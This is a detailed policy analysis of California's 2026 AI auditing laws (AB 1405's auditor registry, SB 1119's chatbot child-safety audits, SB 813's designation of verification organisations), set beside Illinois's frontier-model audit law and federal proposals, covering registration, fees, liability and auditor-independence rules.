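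The operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit report and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, and must keep it confidential. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, though the number of children affected by a missing audit is hard to determine. Families can sue over harm from certain failures to protect children, but not over a skipped audit.

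Business groups opposed SB 1119 less strongly than one might expect. In April 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The letter contrasted the bill with recent proposals to settle the matter by ballot initiative. One of these, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required independent audits of AI companies and sent the reports to the state. After facing that prospect, companies may have found an audit clause negotiated in the legislature easier to accept.

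### The registry and the first chatbot audits

The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section, one for use if AB 1405 failed and one for use if it succeeded. The first requires auditors to be external, competent and free of influence from the operator, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The second omits these rules, and it applies because AB 1405 succeeded. The only rule on auditors left in SB 1119 is its definition of a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor". The drafters evidently expected AB 1405 to supply the other rules.

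AB 1405 exempts any audit required by a law already operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". If those dates fall in 2029, chatbot auditors may be exempt from the rules that SB 1119 omitted in reliance on AB 1405. But which of SB 1119's two versions applies depends on whether AB 1405 "takes effect on or before January 1, 2027", so the legislature expected AB 1405 to take effect in 2027. On that reading, SB 1119 takes effect at the same time as AB 1405, not before it, and its auditors have to register. This does not explain the plural "dates", but it makes the case for covering chatbot audits considerably stronger than the case against.

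Even so, AB 1405's rules of conduct will not cover most of the first round of audits, because they bind only registered auditors and registration is not compulsory until 1 January 2029. An operator could hire an unregistered auditor in September 2028 and receive the report in November, before the January deadline. That auditor could have designed the operator's parental controls the year before, and only the word "independent" in SB 1119 would rule it out. The next audit would not be due until November 2030.

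GovOps can narrow this gap by opening the registry early, as Newsom's September order encourages it to do. An operator could then choose a registered auditor for its 2028 audit, but could also choose an unregistered one. Closing the gap completely would take an amendment to either law. Without one, the first audits that must use a registered auditor will be those of chatbots launched or modified in risky ways from 2029. More will follow when the second round falls due in 2030, and again in 2032, when smaller operators lose their exemption.

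### Older audit duties in California

Some California audit requirements are older than AB 1405, but none was written for AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, in force since January 2026, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that handle large amounts of personal data. The first reports are due in April 2028 from companies with revenue above $100 million, and smaller companies follow over the next two years. A company may use its own staff if they are independent of the security programme they examine. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, data brokers will also need an independent audit every three years from 2028.

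Either audit could involve an AI system. For example, a chatbot company's security controls protect its users' conversation logs. But the privacy agency's regulations and the data broker law were both operative before 2027, so AB 1405 does not apply to these audits on any reading of "effective dates", and they will create no compulsory work for the registry.

The state's own AI is subject to even less outside checking. Existing law, as CalMatters summarises it, requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. This requirement does not oblige agencies to have an outsider examine the systems.

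### Illinois

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models.

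The Illinois act's audit requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that description, such a developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must explain each departure from the act and recommend improvements.

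The audit covers a developer's conduct as well as its paperwork. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's framework to cover matters such as how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. An auditor who finds that a safety committee existed but never met would have a deviation to report.

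Outsiders will learn more from these audits than from those under SB 1119. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Missing the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, so some of this work may start in 2027.

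Auditors who carry out the Illinois audits may also have to register in California, depending again on AB 1405's uncertain "effective dates". The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as AB 1405. If the "effective dates" are in 2027, the Illinois act is not the earlier law and the registration requirement may apply. If they are in 2029, the Illinois act is the earlier law and AB 1405 does not affect its audits.

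### Federal drafts and the White House Accord

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations, and would require every large frontier developer to retain one twice a year. The verifier would have access to unredacted material and staff, and would assess whether the developer complied with the act and whether its framework and risk reduction were adequate. The center could revoke a verifier's licence and refer its findings to the Attorney General.

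An auditor under the federal draft could conclude that a developer had kept every promise in its framework but that the promises were too weak. A covered AI audit under AB 1405 need not assess whether the promises are strong enough. California's voluntary scheme and the federal draft both use the name "IVO", but the federal draft would have guaranteed IVOs clients and given them a harder job.

The White House took a voluntary approach. On 3 December 2026, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes as a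 set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

The companies are thus choosing auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may be embarrassed, but the promise itself carries no fine like the one in Illinois. The Accord could still matter a good deal to AB 1405, because it gives auditors six rich clients two years before California's ban begins. Those auditors will have to register if they are still at work in 2029 and examine controls that SB 53 also makes necessary. AB 1405's exception for audits under earlier laws would not exempt them, since it covers only audits required by a statute or regulation, and the Accord is neither.

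### What a federal override would do

Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. An executive order cannot repeal such laws, but the president's order of December 2025 called for legislation to override many of them. It asked that the proposal spare state protections for children.

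Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would override some state laws. In 2024 the company favoured trying out third-party testing before making it compulsory, arguing that nobody yet knew which standards would work. According to the Assembly committee, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in a June 2026 essay for mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and compared the right regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration. In a framework published alongside the essay, the company suggested exploring licences for evaluators.

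Anthropic then circulated a more modest bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

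A federal law could weaken AB 1405 without mentioning auditors. If Congress displaced SB 53 but left AB 1405 in place, state law would no longer require a developer to follow its safety framework. Most of the controls in that framework would then no longer be "necessary for compliance with state law", and an unregistered firm could audit them. AB 1405 would lose its most prominent subject, and SB 1119's chatbot audits would probably become the registry's main work. If Congress went further and made federal licensing the only test of who may audit a frontier developer, it would also displace AB 1405's registration rule for those audits.

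### Whether auditors or mandates should come first

Supporters of AB 1405 argue for regulating auditors first, in four steps:

- Californian legislators kept proposing compulsory audits and kept giving them up.
- They gave them up because there was no accepted way to tell who was fit to do the work.
- State rules on auditors would remove that obstacle.
- The state should therefore write those rules before it requires audits.

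The record shows that lawmakers have proposed audit requirements and then retreated from them, but the reason is much less certain. The Assembly committee took its explanation from a letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Those groups had other reasons to dislike compulsory audits, starting with the cost. They were also opposing a bill that would have supplied some of what they said was missing. The committee called this only a "possible explanation" but then drew a firmer conclusion from it.

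SB 1119's audit mandate passed within a day of AB 1405 and relied on its rules, but it didn't depend on AB 1405 passing. Had AB 1405 failed, an alternate version of SB 1119's audit section would have required the same audits of the same operators by the same date, from auditors bound by a short set of rules in SB 1119 itself. Illinois likewise required audits without building a registry. This suggests the supporters were wrong, since a legislature can evidently require audits and regulate the auditors in a single law.

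There is still a narrower argument for AB 1405. If each audit law sets its own rules for auditors, the rules will differ, and a firm working under five laws will have to follow five definitions of a conflict of interest. With common rules, the legislature would not have to write new ones for each law and auditors would not have to learn them. This is a reason to adopt common rules at some point, but it does not show that they had to come before the audit laws.

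A registry also may not produce more auditors. Firms train staff when they expect customers, and a mandate guarantees customers, while a registry only charges a fee. If GovOps recovered $5 million a year, the low end of its 2025 estimate, from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000, which might well keep small specialist laboratories away. An alternative is to require audits from a distant date so that firms have time to prepare. Illinois gave them about 18 months, and SB 1119 gave them nearly 28. The supporters' best answer is that a guaranteed market with weak rules attracts the cheapest auditors, and that companies come to expect whatever standards the first auditors accept. The 2028 chatbot audits will test whether this happens.

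The Business Software Alliance (BSA) starts from the premise that different risks need different remedies, which is true, as SB 1119 illustrates. The law requires chatbots to turn off push notifications for children by default. Anyone with a phone and a child's account can check that, so an audit would be a waste of money. An audit does suit the law's requirement of a protocol for users in crisis, because only someone with access to the operator's records can find out whether staff follow it.

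AB 1405 requires no audits, and each mandate still needs its own vote. The law therefore does not legally commit the state to audits before anyone has identified the problem, as BSA argues a general framework for auditors would. Legislators began SB 1119 with a particular danger to children and then chose audits as one of several remedies. Newsom also signed laws that September on automated dismissals and biased clinical tools, which rely on human review and a duty of reasonable care. The registry had not displaced other remedies, but legislators had drafted those bills before it existed, so the evidence is early.

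BSA can fairly reply that the pressure would build slowly, as registered auditors began to lobby for work. That reply is more convincing for ordinary AI products than for frontier models, where the danger is no longer hypothetical. By June 2026, even Amodei, whose company would be subject to the tests, had written that the risks were "clearly here".

### Whether state rules fragment the market

Opponents also object to any state setting its own rules. AI developers sell the same model everywhere, so each new state regime adds cost. According to the Assembly committee, TechNet pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned of several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. It added that California risked creating two parallel audit regimes of its own, one under SB 813 and one in the chatbot bills.

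So far, the warning has mostly not come true for the duties on developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created "what is essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Illinois requires a report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Differences like this mean that, in practice, all developers follow the strictest state's rule, which is a manageable burden.

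Two audit mandates do not always duplicate each other. A large company with a frontier model and a chatbot for teenagers may need a yearly audit for Illinois and one every two years for SB 1119. SB 1119 accepts an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar. The Illinois audit would not qualify because it covers catastrophic risks, so the company would pay for two audits that check different things.

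TechNet's concern about parallel regimes within California has a firmer basis. The legislature partly addressed it by giving SB 1119 nearly the same definition of an audit as AB 1405 and letting AB 1405 govern the auditors. But the two laws' rules on records are still in tension. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documentation that supports its results for at least ten years, while SB 1119 lets an operator stop the auditor from copying, retaining or removing materials. An auditor could perhaps satisfy both by keeping its own working notes and leaving the operator's records in place, but SB 1119 also allows restrictions on note-taking.

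The rules on who may audit could become much more fragmented. Under the laws and drafts of 2026, one firm might register in California, prove its competence in Illinois and apply for a licence in Washington, all to examine the same developer's controls. AB 1405 does not recognise another government's approval of an auditor. GovOps could use its power to make regulations to reduce the duplication, for example by accepting a copy of a federal application where it contains the information AB 1405 requires.

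## Registration compared with licensing, accreditation and designation

AB 1405 bars anyone from selling a covered AI audit without registering, much as a licensing law would, but GovOps checks far less than a licensing board does. It collects and publishes information from auditors, and clients must judge an auditor's quality themselves. SB 813, the companion law, adds a more selective status called designation, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risk.

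### What an auditor files

The enacted text of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, requires each auditor that registers to give GovOps:

- its business name
- its business contact information
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered AI audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
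- a standard operating procedure, which is a document on how it carries out audits

The procedure has to refer to any standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also has to describe the basis for any claims the auditor makes about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are. For example, a firm that tells customers its test catches 95 per cent of a chatbot's dangerous replies would have to explain the figure, perhaps by describing a trial on 2,000 conversations that human reviewers had already sorted. An auditor may make "reasonable redactions" to protect trade secrets, including in the copy it gives GovOps, so the agency may never see the full procedure unless it investigates the auditor.

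The 2025 bill required more evidence from auditors than the final text does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a version under which auditors had to supply documents substantiating their claims, name the bodies behind their certificates, and list the types of AI system they were enrolling to audit. The final text requires a list of laws instead of types of system. A hospital seeking an audit of its triage program's controls might therefore find 40 firms listed under the same statute, none of them required to say in its entry whether it had ever worked on medical software, though a firm could mention this in its description.

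The list of laws is also a problem for new firms. It covers the laws under which an auditor "conducts" covered AI audits, but from 2029 a firm may not conduct any until it is registered. GovOps will presumably have to accept a list of the laws under which a new firm plans to conduct audits.

An auditor must update its information within 90 days of "making any change" that materially affects its published entry. If it drops a service on 1 March, the entry can stay out of date until 30 May. The wording fits an auditor's own decisions better than events outside its control. An auditor that lost its accreditation might argue that the accreditation body had made the change. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave a false credential on a state website.

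From 1 January 2029, GovOps issues each registered auditor a unique number, which the auditor must display clearly on all advertising for covered AI audits. The number does not have to appear on the audit report, so a recipient may have to look up the auditor by name. Registration carries an annual fee. GovOps must also state prominently on its website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

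### Who can register

AB 1405 does not require an examination or any minimum education or experience. An auditor must list any certificates it holds, but none are required. The law gives no grounds for refusing an applicant and does not mention a decision to approve one. Anyone who assesses AI for others, files complete information and pays the fee seems entitled to a place on the registry.

Two recent graduates who have never audited anything could form a company and apply for registration a few days later, with a procedure adapted from a published standard. GovOps could return an incomplete application, but no clause lets it reject them for lack of knowledge. Their inexperience matters under the law only when they take on a client, because a registered auditor must assign a team with the skills for that audit. If the graduates audited a frontier developer, they would probably break this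 rule, but GovOps might not find out unless someone complained.

GovOps can adopt regulations and additional professional standards, including standards of competence. It could probably use these powers to require training for auditors who are already registered. An entrance test would be easier to challenge in court, because the legislature listed in detail what applicants must supply and did not include qualifications. The law also does not prohibit an auditor from reapplying after GovOps removes it from the registry.

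There is a reasonable case for letting auditors register without passing an exam or holding a degree. Nobody has settled which qualifications make a good AI auditor, and an exam written in 2028 could test the wrong skills by 2030. A degree requirement might exclude self-taught security researchers who are very good at breaking safeguards. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, described the 2025 requirements as "very basic" and as a starting point.

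In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2026, four trade groups opposing the bill asked for professionals with "appropriate certification confirming their credentials". A registry that accepts auditors without certificates does not meet that demand.

### Licences and accreditation

A licensing board examines people before they practise. To become a certified public accountant in California, a candidate must have a degree and supervised work experience and pass a national examination. The California Board of Accountancy can refuse anyone who does not meet these requirements. The board objected to AB 1405 in 2025, predicting "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits" and overlapping regulation. The final law gives accountants special treatment but puts them on the same registry as firms that no board has examined.

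Accreditation is a check on the auditor. A developer that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, hires a certifier to check its practices against the standard. An accreditation body, usually a private organisation, checks the certifier by reading its procedures, reviewing its staff's qualifications and watching them do an audit. A certifier can often work without accreditation, but clients may not accept its certificates.

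| | Registration under AB 1405 | Accountant's licence | Accreditation | Designation under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | GovOps | California Board of Accountancy | An accreditation body | GovOps |
| What the applicant needs | Complete information and a fee | Education, experience and an examination pass | Competent staff and sound procedures, judged against a published standard | Expertise in assessing AI risk, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
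| Whether the work requires it | Yes, for covered AI audits from 2029 | Yes, for opinions on financial statements | Usually not by law | No |

### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to publish the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and any documents GovOps needs to verify the application. AB 1405 does not require such documents for registration.

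In writing the criteria, GovOps must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics behind its assessment. It must also consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. It could charge a flat $300,000 for an assessment, for example, but not $200,000 plus a $100,000 bonus for a favourable result. The ban does not remove the less direct incentive to please a client who might return next year.

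GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider false statements in the application, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold details of unreleased models that thieves or foreign governments would want.

Each IVO reports every year to GovOps and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application information, and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted report for five years.

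The final law does not require the report to cover how many systems the IVO assessed or what it found, so legislators will learn how IVOs work but not necessarily whether the AI they examine is safe. A May 2025 version of the bill, as described by the Senate Appropriations Committee, would have required combined results and an account of whether companies had made the requested changes.

SB 813 sets no date for the first designation and does not expressly require GovOps to designate anyone. It also reserves no work for IVOs, and a company may hire any auditor or none. The main benefit of designation is therefore reputation, which fits the "voluntary flexible framework" described by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. From 2029, an IVO that sells covered AI audits will also need to register under AB 1405.

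In a letter of 25 August 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications. The bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation, or independently validated methods. The enacted text does not require these either, though GovOps could add all four to its criteria. BSA would have preferred California to rely on established accreditation.

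Accreditation would suit audits of internal controls, because published standards for managing AI already exist. It would suit newer kinds of risk assessment less well. An accreditation body could confirm that a laboratory follows its own procedure for testing whether a model would evade human control, but it could not easily tell whether the procedure works while experts still disagree about what a good test looks like. But GovOps has the same difficulty, and BSA is right that a state title can make an unproven method look reliable.

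### From immunity to a rule of evidence

The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, offered companies a much larger reward. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

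The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". In its hypothetical example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held the company or the developer liable. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify.

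McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption in developers' favour, which was still in the bill in mid-2025. An injured person could have overcome this presumption with evidence that the developer had been careless. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption was worth much less to developers than immunity. Its main effect might have been on juries and settlement talks.

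By January 2026 the bill no longer offered protection from liability. According to a Senate floor analysis, a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission within GovOps would have designated the certifiers, now called IVOs, and they would still have certified individual models. TechNet complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", which was fair, since a company would now be paying for a certificate with no legal benefit.

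The June 2026 version gave the commission seven members and moved it to a different agency. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it, and IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments in July added a rule about audits as evidence in lawsuits, and that rule is in the final law.

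The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed SB 813's "contingency language" on 13 August, according to its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). This was evidently the clause that would have made the bill operative only if AB 1405 became law. Further amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards and gave the remaining work to GovOps. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against.

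The August changes made an IVO's conclusions harder to interpret. Under the June version, a favourable assessment would have meant that a model met a published advanced standard. Under the enacted law, each IVO proposes its own methods, so two IVOs with the same state designation could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions.

To reduce this risk, GovOps could require some common methods in its criteria. It must convene working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. The companies' engineers know the systems best, but their employers have an interest in tests that their models can pass.

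### An audit as evidence in a lawsuit

SB 813 makes an audit performed under a standard "identified under this chapter" relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. If a triage program missed a heart attack and the patient's family sued the developer, the developer could show that an auditor had examined the program under such a standard six months earlier. The family could answer that the auditor never looked at how the program handled patients over 80, or had found a fault that the developer ignored. The jury would weigh the evidence from both sides, so an audit could hurt the company that paid for it.

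The rule does not depend on who performed the audit, so hiring an IVO brings no special advantage in court. The rule may also change little, because courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

It is also unclear which standards count. BSA complained that the bill does not establish who identifies a standard or how. The criteria that GovOps must publish are for choosing IVOs, not for conducting audits. If GovOps never publishes a list of audit standards, lawyers could argue over whether a mention in a working group's report is enough for a standard to count.

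BSA's other worry was that companies would feel forced to buy audits as a legal defence. SB 813 rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but an injured person can still argue that a careful company would have had an audit. BSA asked for wording that would have prevented a court from treating the lack of an audit as proof of fault in itself, but the final text doesn't include it. Some pressure to buy audits is reasonable. If a $100,000 audit would probably have caught a defect that killed someone, a jury should be able to hear that the company decided against it.

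### What registration could cost

AB 1405's fees may not exceed the reasonable costs of administering the law. GovOps estimated those costs at $5 million to $10 million a year for the 2025 version.

The fee per auditor depends mostly on how many auditors share that cost. The figures below assume that the enacted scheme costs the same as the 2025 version, that fees cover the full cost and that every auditor pays an equal share.

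| Yearly cost | 50 auditors | 500 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100,000 each | $10,000 each |
| $10 million | $200,000 each | $20,000 each |

At first, the registry seems more likely to have about 50 auditors than 500, because few laws require an AI audit. If the fee were $100,000, an accounting firm that does 40 covered audits a year could recover it by adding $2,500 to each bill, but a specialist laboratory that does only one would have to add the full $100,000.

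High fees could also rise further as auditors leave. If 50 auditors each owed $200,000 and ten left, the remaining 40 would owe $250,000 each, and more might then leave.

In practice the fee will probably be lower. The law caps fees at GovOps's costs but does not require them to cover those costs, and the 2025 estimate listed both fees and the state's General Fund as funding sources. GovOps will almost certainly need some public money at the start because it has to build the registry before it can charge anyone to use it. The yearly cost may also fall once the website is built, though investigations could raise it.

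GovOps could also base the fee on how many covered audits a firm performs. California's constitution generally requires each payer's share of a regulatory fee to be reasonably related to the burden the payer creates or the benefit it receives. A firm with 40 audits plausibly creates more work for the agency than a firm with one, so this scale should be easier to defend than a simple discount for small firms.

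SB 813 has no fee, although earlier versions would have charged applicants and designated organisations. AB 1405's fees cannot fund SB 813, because the legislature may spend them only on administering AB 1405. GovOps will therefore need other money to vet IVOs, and checking their methods is likely to take more expertise than running the registry.

### Opening on the day the ban begins

If GovOps waits until its deadline, the registry will open on the day the ban begins, which is a Monday and a public holiday. If 60 firms applied that morning and staff processed ten applications each working day, the last ten firms would have to wait until 9 January. AB 1405's clause on audits required by earlier laws might protect some of their work, but the law has no grace period for voluntary audits already under way, so firms doing those would have to stop work or break the law.

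The wording allows GovOps to prevent this. The ban applies to anyone who is not "registered" and does not mention the numbers that GovOps issues to auditors after they register. GovOps could therefore accept registrations in October 2028 and issue the numbers in January. Firms could then keep working on January 1, though they could not advertise covered audits until they had a number to display.

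GovOps could also adopt a regulation under which an auditor is registered once it has filed complete information and paid the fee. This would fit a law that includes no approval decision, and auditors could register through an online form in minutes. But GovOps would have even less chance to notice a false or incomplete filing before the auditor started work.

### When clients take a listing for approval

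Clients may assume that the state has checked a registered auditor's competence. Californians already see licence numbers in builders' advertisements, and builders generally get those only after showing years of experience and passing examinations. An AI auditor's registration number will look much the same. GovOps's website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but the auditor's advertisements, where clients are more likely to see the number, need not.

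The bill's supporters encouraged some of this confidence. The Assembly committee's April 2025 analysis said the bill "legitimizes the growing market of AI auditors". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy expected enrollment to help the public judge how trustworthy auditors were. The registry can help with that if clients read the auditors' procedures and check their certificates, but a client who looks only for a registry number will learn very little about the auditor's skill.

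The registration number is still useful because it shows that the auditor is bound by the state's rules of conduct and that there is somewhere to complain, but a client cannot conclude anything more from it.

The risk with designation is different: people may mistake the state's approval of an IVO for approval of the models it assesses. GovOps will have judged the IVO's expertise, and clients can reasonably give that judgement some weight. SB 813's disclaimer covers AI systems and models but not the IVOs themselves. If a developer advertised, for example, that a "state-designated" organisation had assessed its model, readers could conclude that California considers the model safe.

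GovOps could probably reduce the confusion over registration by requiring auditors to print the no-endorsement notice beside their number. It could also state at the top of each registry entry that the agency has not tested the auditor's competence. That would be more useful than a general notice elsewhere on the website, since a client comparing auditors would see it before choosing.

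## Independence from the company being audited

AB 1405 sets seven standards of conduct for registered auditors, five of which concern independence from the company being audited, according to the enacted text on CalMatters. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence code instead.

### The five rules and whom they bind

Four of the five rules apply to the "registered AI auditor", which will usually be a firm, and the fifth applies to the people on the audit team.

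| Enacted rule | Whom it binds | Nearest rule in the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| No audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity | The firm | No financial interest in the auditee except pay for an audit |
| No audit of the auditor's own work | The firm | None |
| No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit | The individual | No accepting a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit |
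| No assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a job at the auditee with a material role in the subject of the audit | The firm | No audit if the auditee had employed the auditor in the past 12 months |
| Impartial judgement in planning, conducting and reporting the audit | The firm | A ban on knowingly making material misstatements in the report |

GovOps can enforce the rule on interests without showing that a tie affected the audit's result. For example, a firm that owns $2 million of a developer's shares may not audit that developer, even if its report would have been fair. The rule covers financial, business and employment ties and any "other" interest or relationship, which could include a loan, a jointly sold product or a marriage.

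It is less clear whose ties count. A lead auditor's husband might run safety testing at the developer, even though the firm's only tie to the developer is the contract. GovOps would probably decide that the marriage compromises the firm's independence, since a firm can only form a judgement through its staff. The case of a junior analyst with $3,000 of the developer's shares in a retirement account is harder to decide. The rules for financial auditors specify which relatives, ranks and holdings matter. AB 1405 lets GovOps add professional standards on independence, so it could adopt a similar list.

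The ban on self-review covers anything the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee, and it has no time limit. It could conflict with the auditor's duty to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. An auditor that recommends a second sign-off on model releases in 2029 may have to check that sign-off in 2030. Legislators almost certainly did not mean to forbid this. In April 2025 the Assembly privacy committee noticed that the bill as introduced would have stopped an auditor from auditing the same company twice, called this unintended and had it corrected. The line is probably best drawn between recommending a control and writing it. An auditor that drafts the sign-off procedure, sets its thresholds and trains the staff has designed the control.

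The rule against seeking a job with the developer applies to individual auditors, but most of them will not be registered in their own names and so have no registration to lose. GovOps would have to act against the firm instead, even if the employee had interviewed in secret. The developer breaks no rule by offering an auditor a job. The rule also applies only "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could leave the team and start job talks with the developer while former teammates finish the report.

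Under the rule on assignments, a developer's former payroll clerk could join an audit of its safety controls immediately, but the engineer who ran its release tests would have to wait a year. A freelance contractor who ran the same tests might not have to wait at all, because the rule covers only people the auditee "employed". Once the year had passed, the engineer could even audit a filter she had built herself. The ban on self-review would not clearly stop her, because "the auditor" is her new firm, which did not work on the filter. If she worked for herself, she would be the auditor, and the ban would apply permanently.

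The duty of impartial judgement covers an auditor's conduct whether or not it has ties to the developer. A firm that lets the developer pick which three releases to examine has probably broken this duty, even if the firm owns no shares in the developer and nobody on the audit team wants a job there.

### Why ordinary fees are allowed

An audit fee is a financial interest, so a strict reading of the rule on such interests could disqualify every auditor that charges its client. AB 1405 therefore provides that "reasonable compensation" for performing a covered audit is not, "by itself", a prohibited interest. The legislature had little choice, because it had set up no public fund to pay for audits.

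The exemption covers only pay for the audit, so a firm that also earns $3 million for building the developer's incident-reporting software cannot rely on it for that money. If three firms quote about $200,000 for an audit and the developer pays a fourth $2 million, the extra money looks like payment for something else. The words "by itself" also let GovOps consider a fee together with other facts.

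### What changed from the 2025 text

The 2025 text prohibited any financial interest in the auditee apart from pay for an audit, so owning a single share would have disqualified an auditor. That rule was easy to apply but sometimes unreasonable. The enacted rule requires a judgement about how much a tie matters, which gives auditors more room to argue, but it also covers friendships, family ties and business dealings that the 2025 text might have missed.

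The more serious loss is the 12-month ban on auditors joining the company they audited. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and a ban weakens that reason by delaying the job. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the 2025 text's two employment bans were meant "to prevent possible collusion". The Assembly committee had added the ban on recent employees to "further restrict the revolving door".

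The 2025 version, however, drafted both bans poorly. The ban on later employment applied to the "enrolled AI auditor", which could be a firm, so an employee who moved from an auditing firm to a developer could have argued that the ban bound only her old firm. The other ban applied if the auditee had "employed the auditor" in the previous 12 months. If hiring a firm counts as employing it, a developer could not have used the same firm for yearly audits. The enacted rules avoid both problems by referring to individuals and the positions they held. The drafters could have fixed the ban on later employment in the same way, but they removed it.

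Neither chamber's analysis of the August 2026 text explains why. A likely reason is that California law generally disfavors restrictions on changing jobs. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements, and the 2025 text had to override it expressly. The supply of auditors may have mattered too. Few people know enough about frontier models to audit a developer's safeguards, and some would refuse the work if it barred them for a year from jobs at the companies most likely to hire them.

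The accountancy profession may also have influenced the rewrite. CalCPA (2026), the professional association of California's accountants, urged lawmakers in its 2026 legislative packet to build on the profession's framework and avoid relying on "providers without comparable independence". The enacted rules on objectivity, integrity and self-review resemble long-standing accounting rules. This influence could explain what the legislature added but not the missing ban, since auditors of listed companies have their own cooling-off rule.

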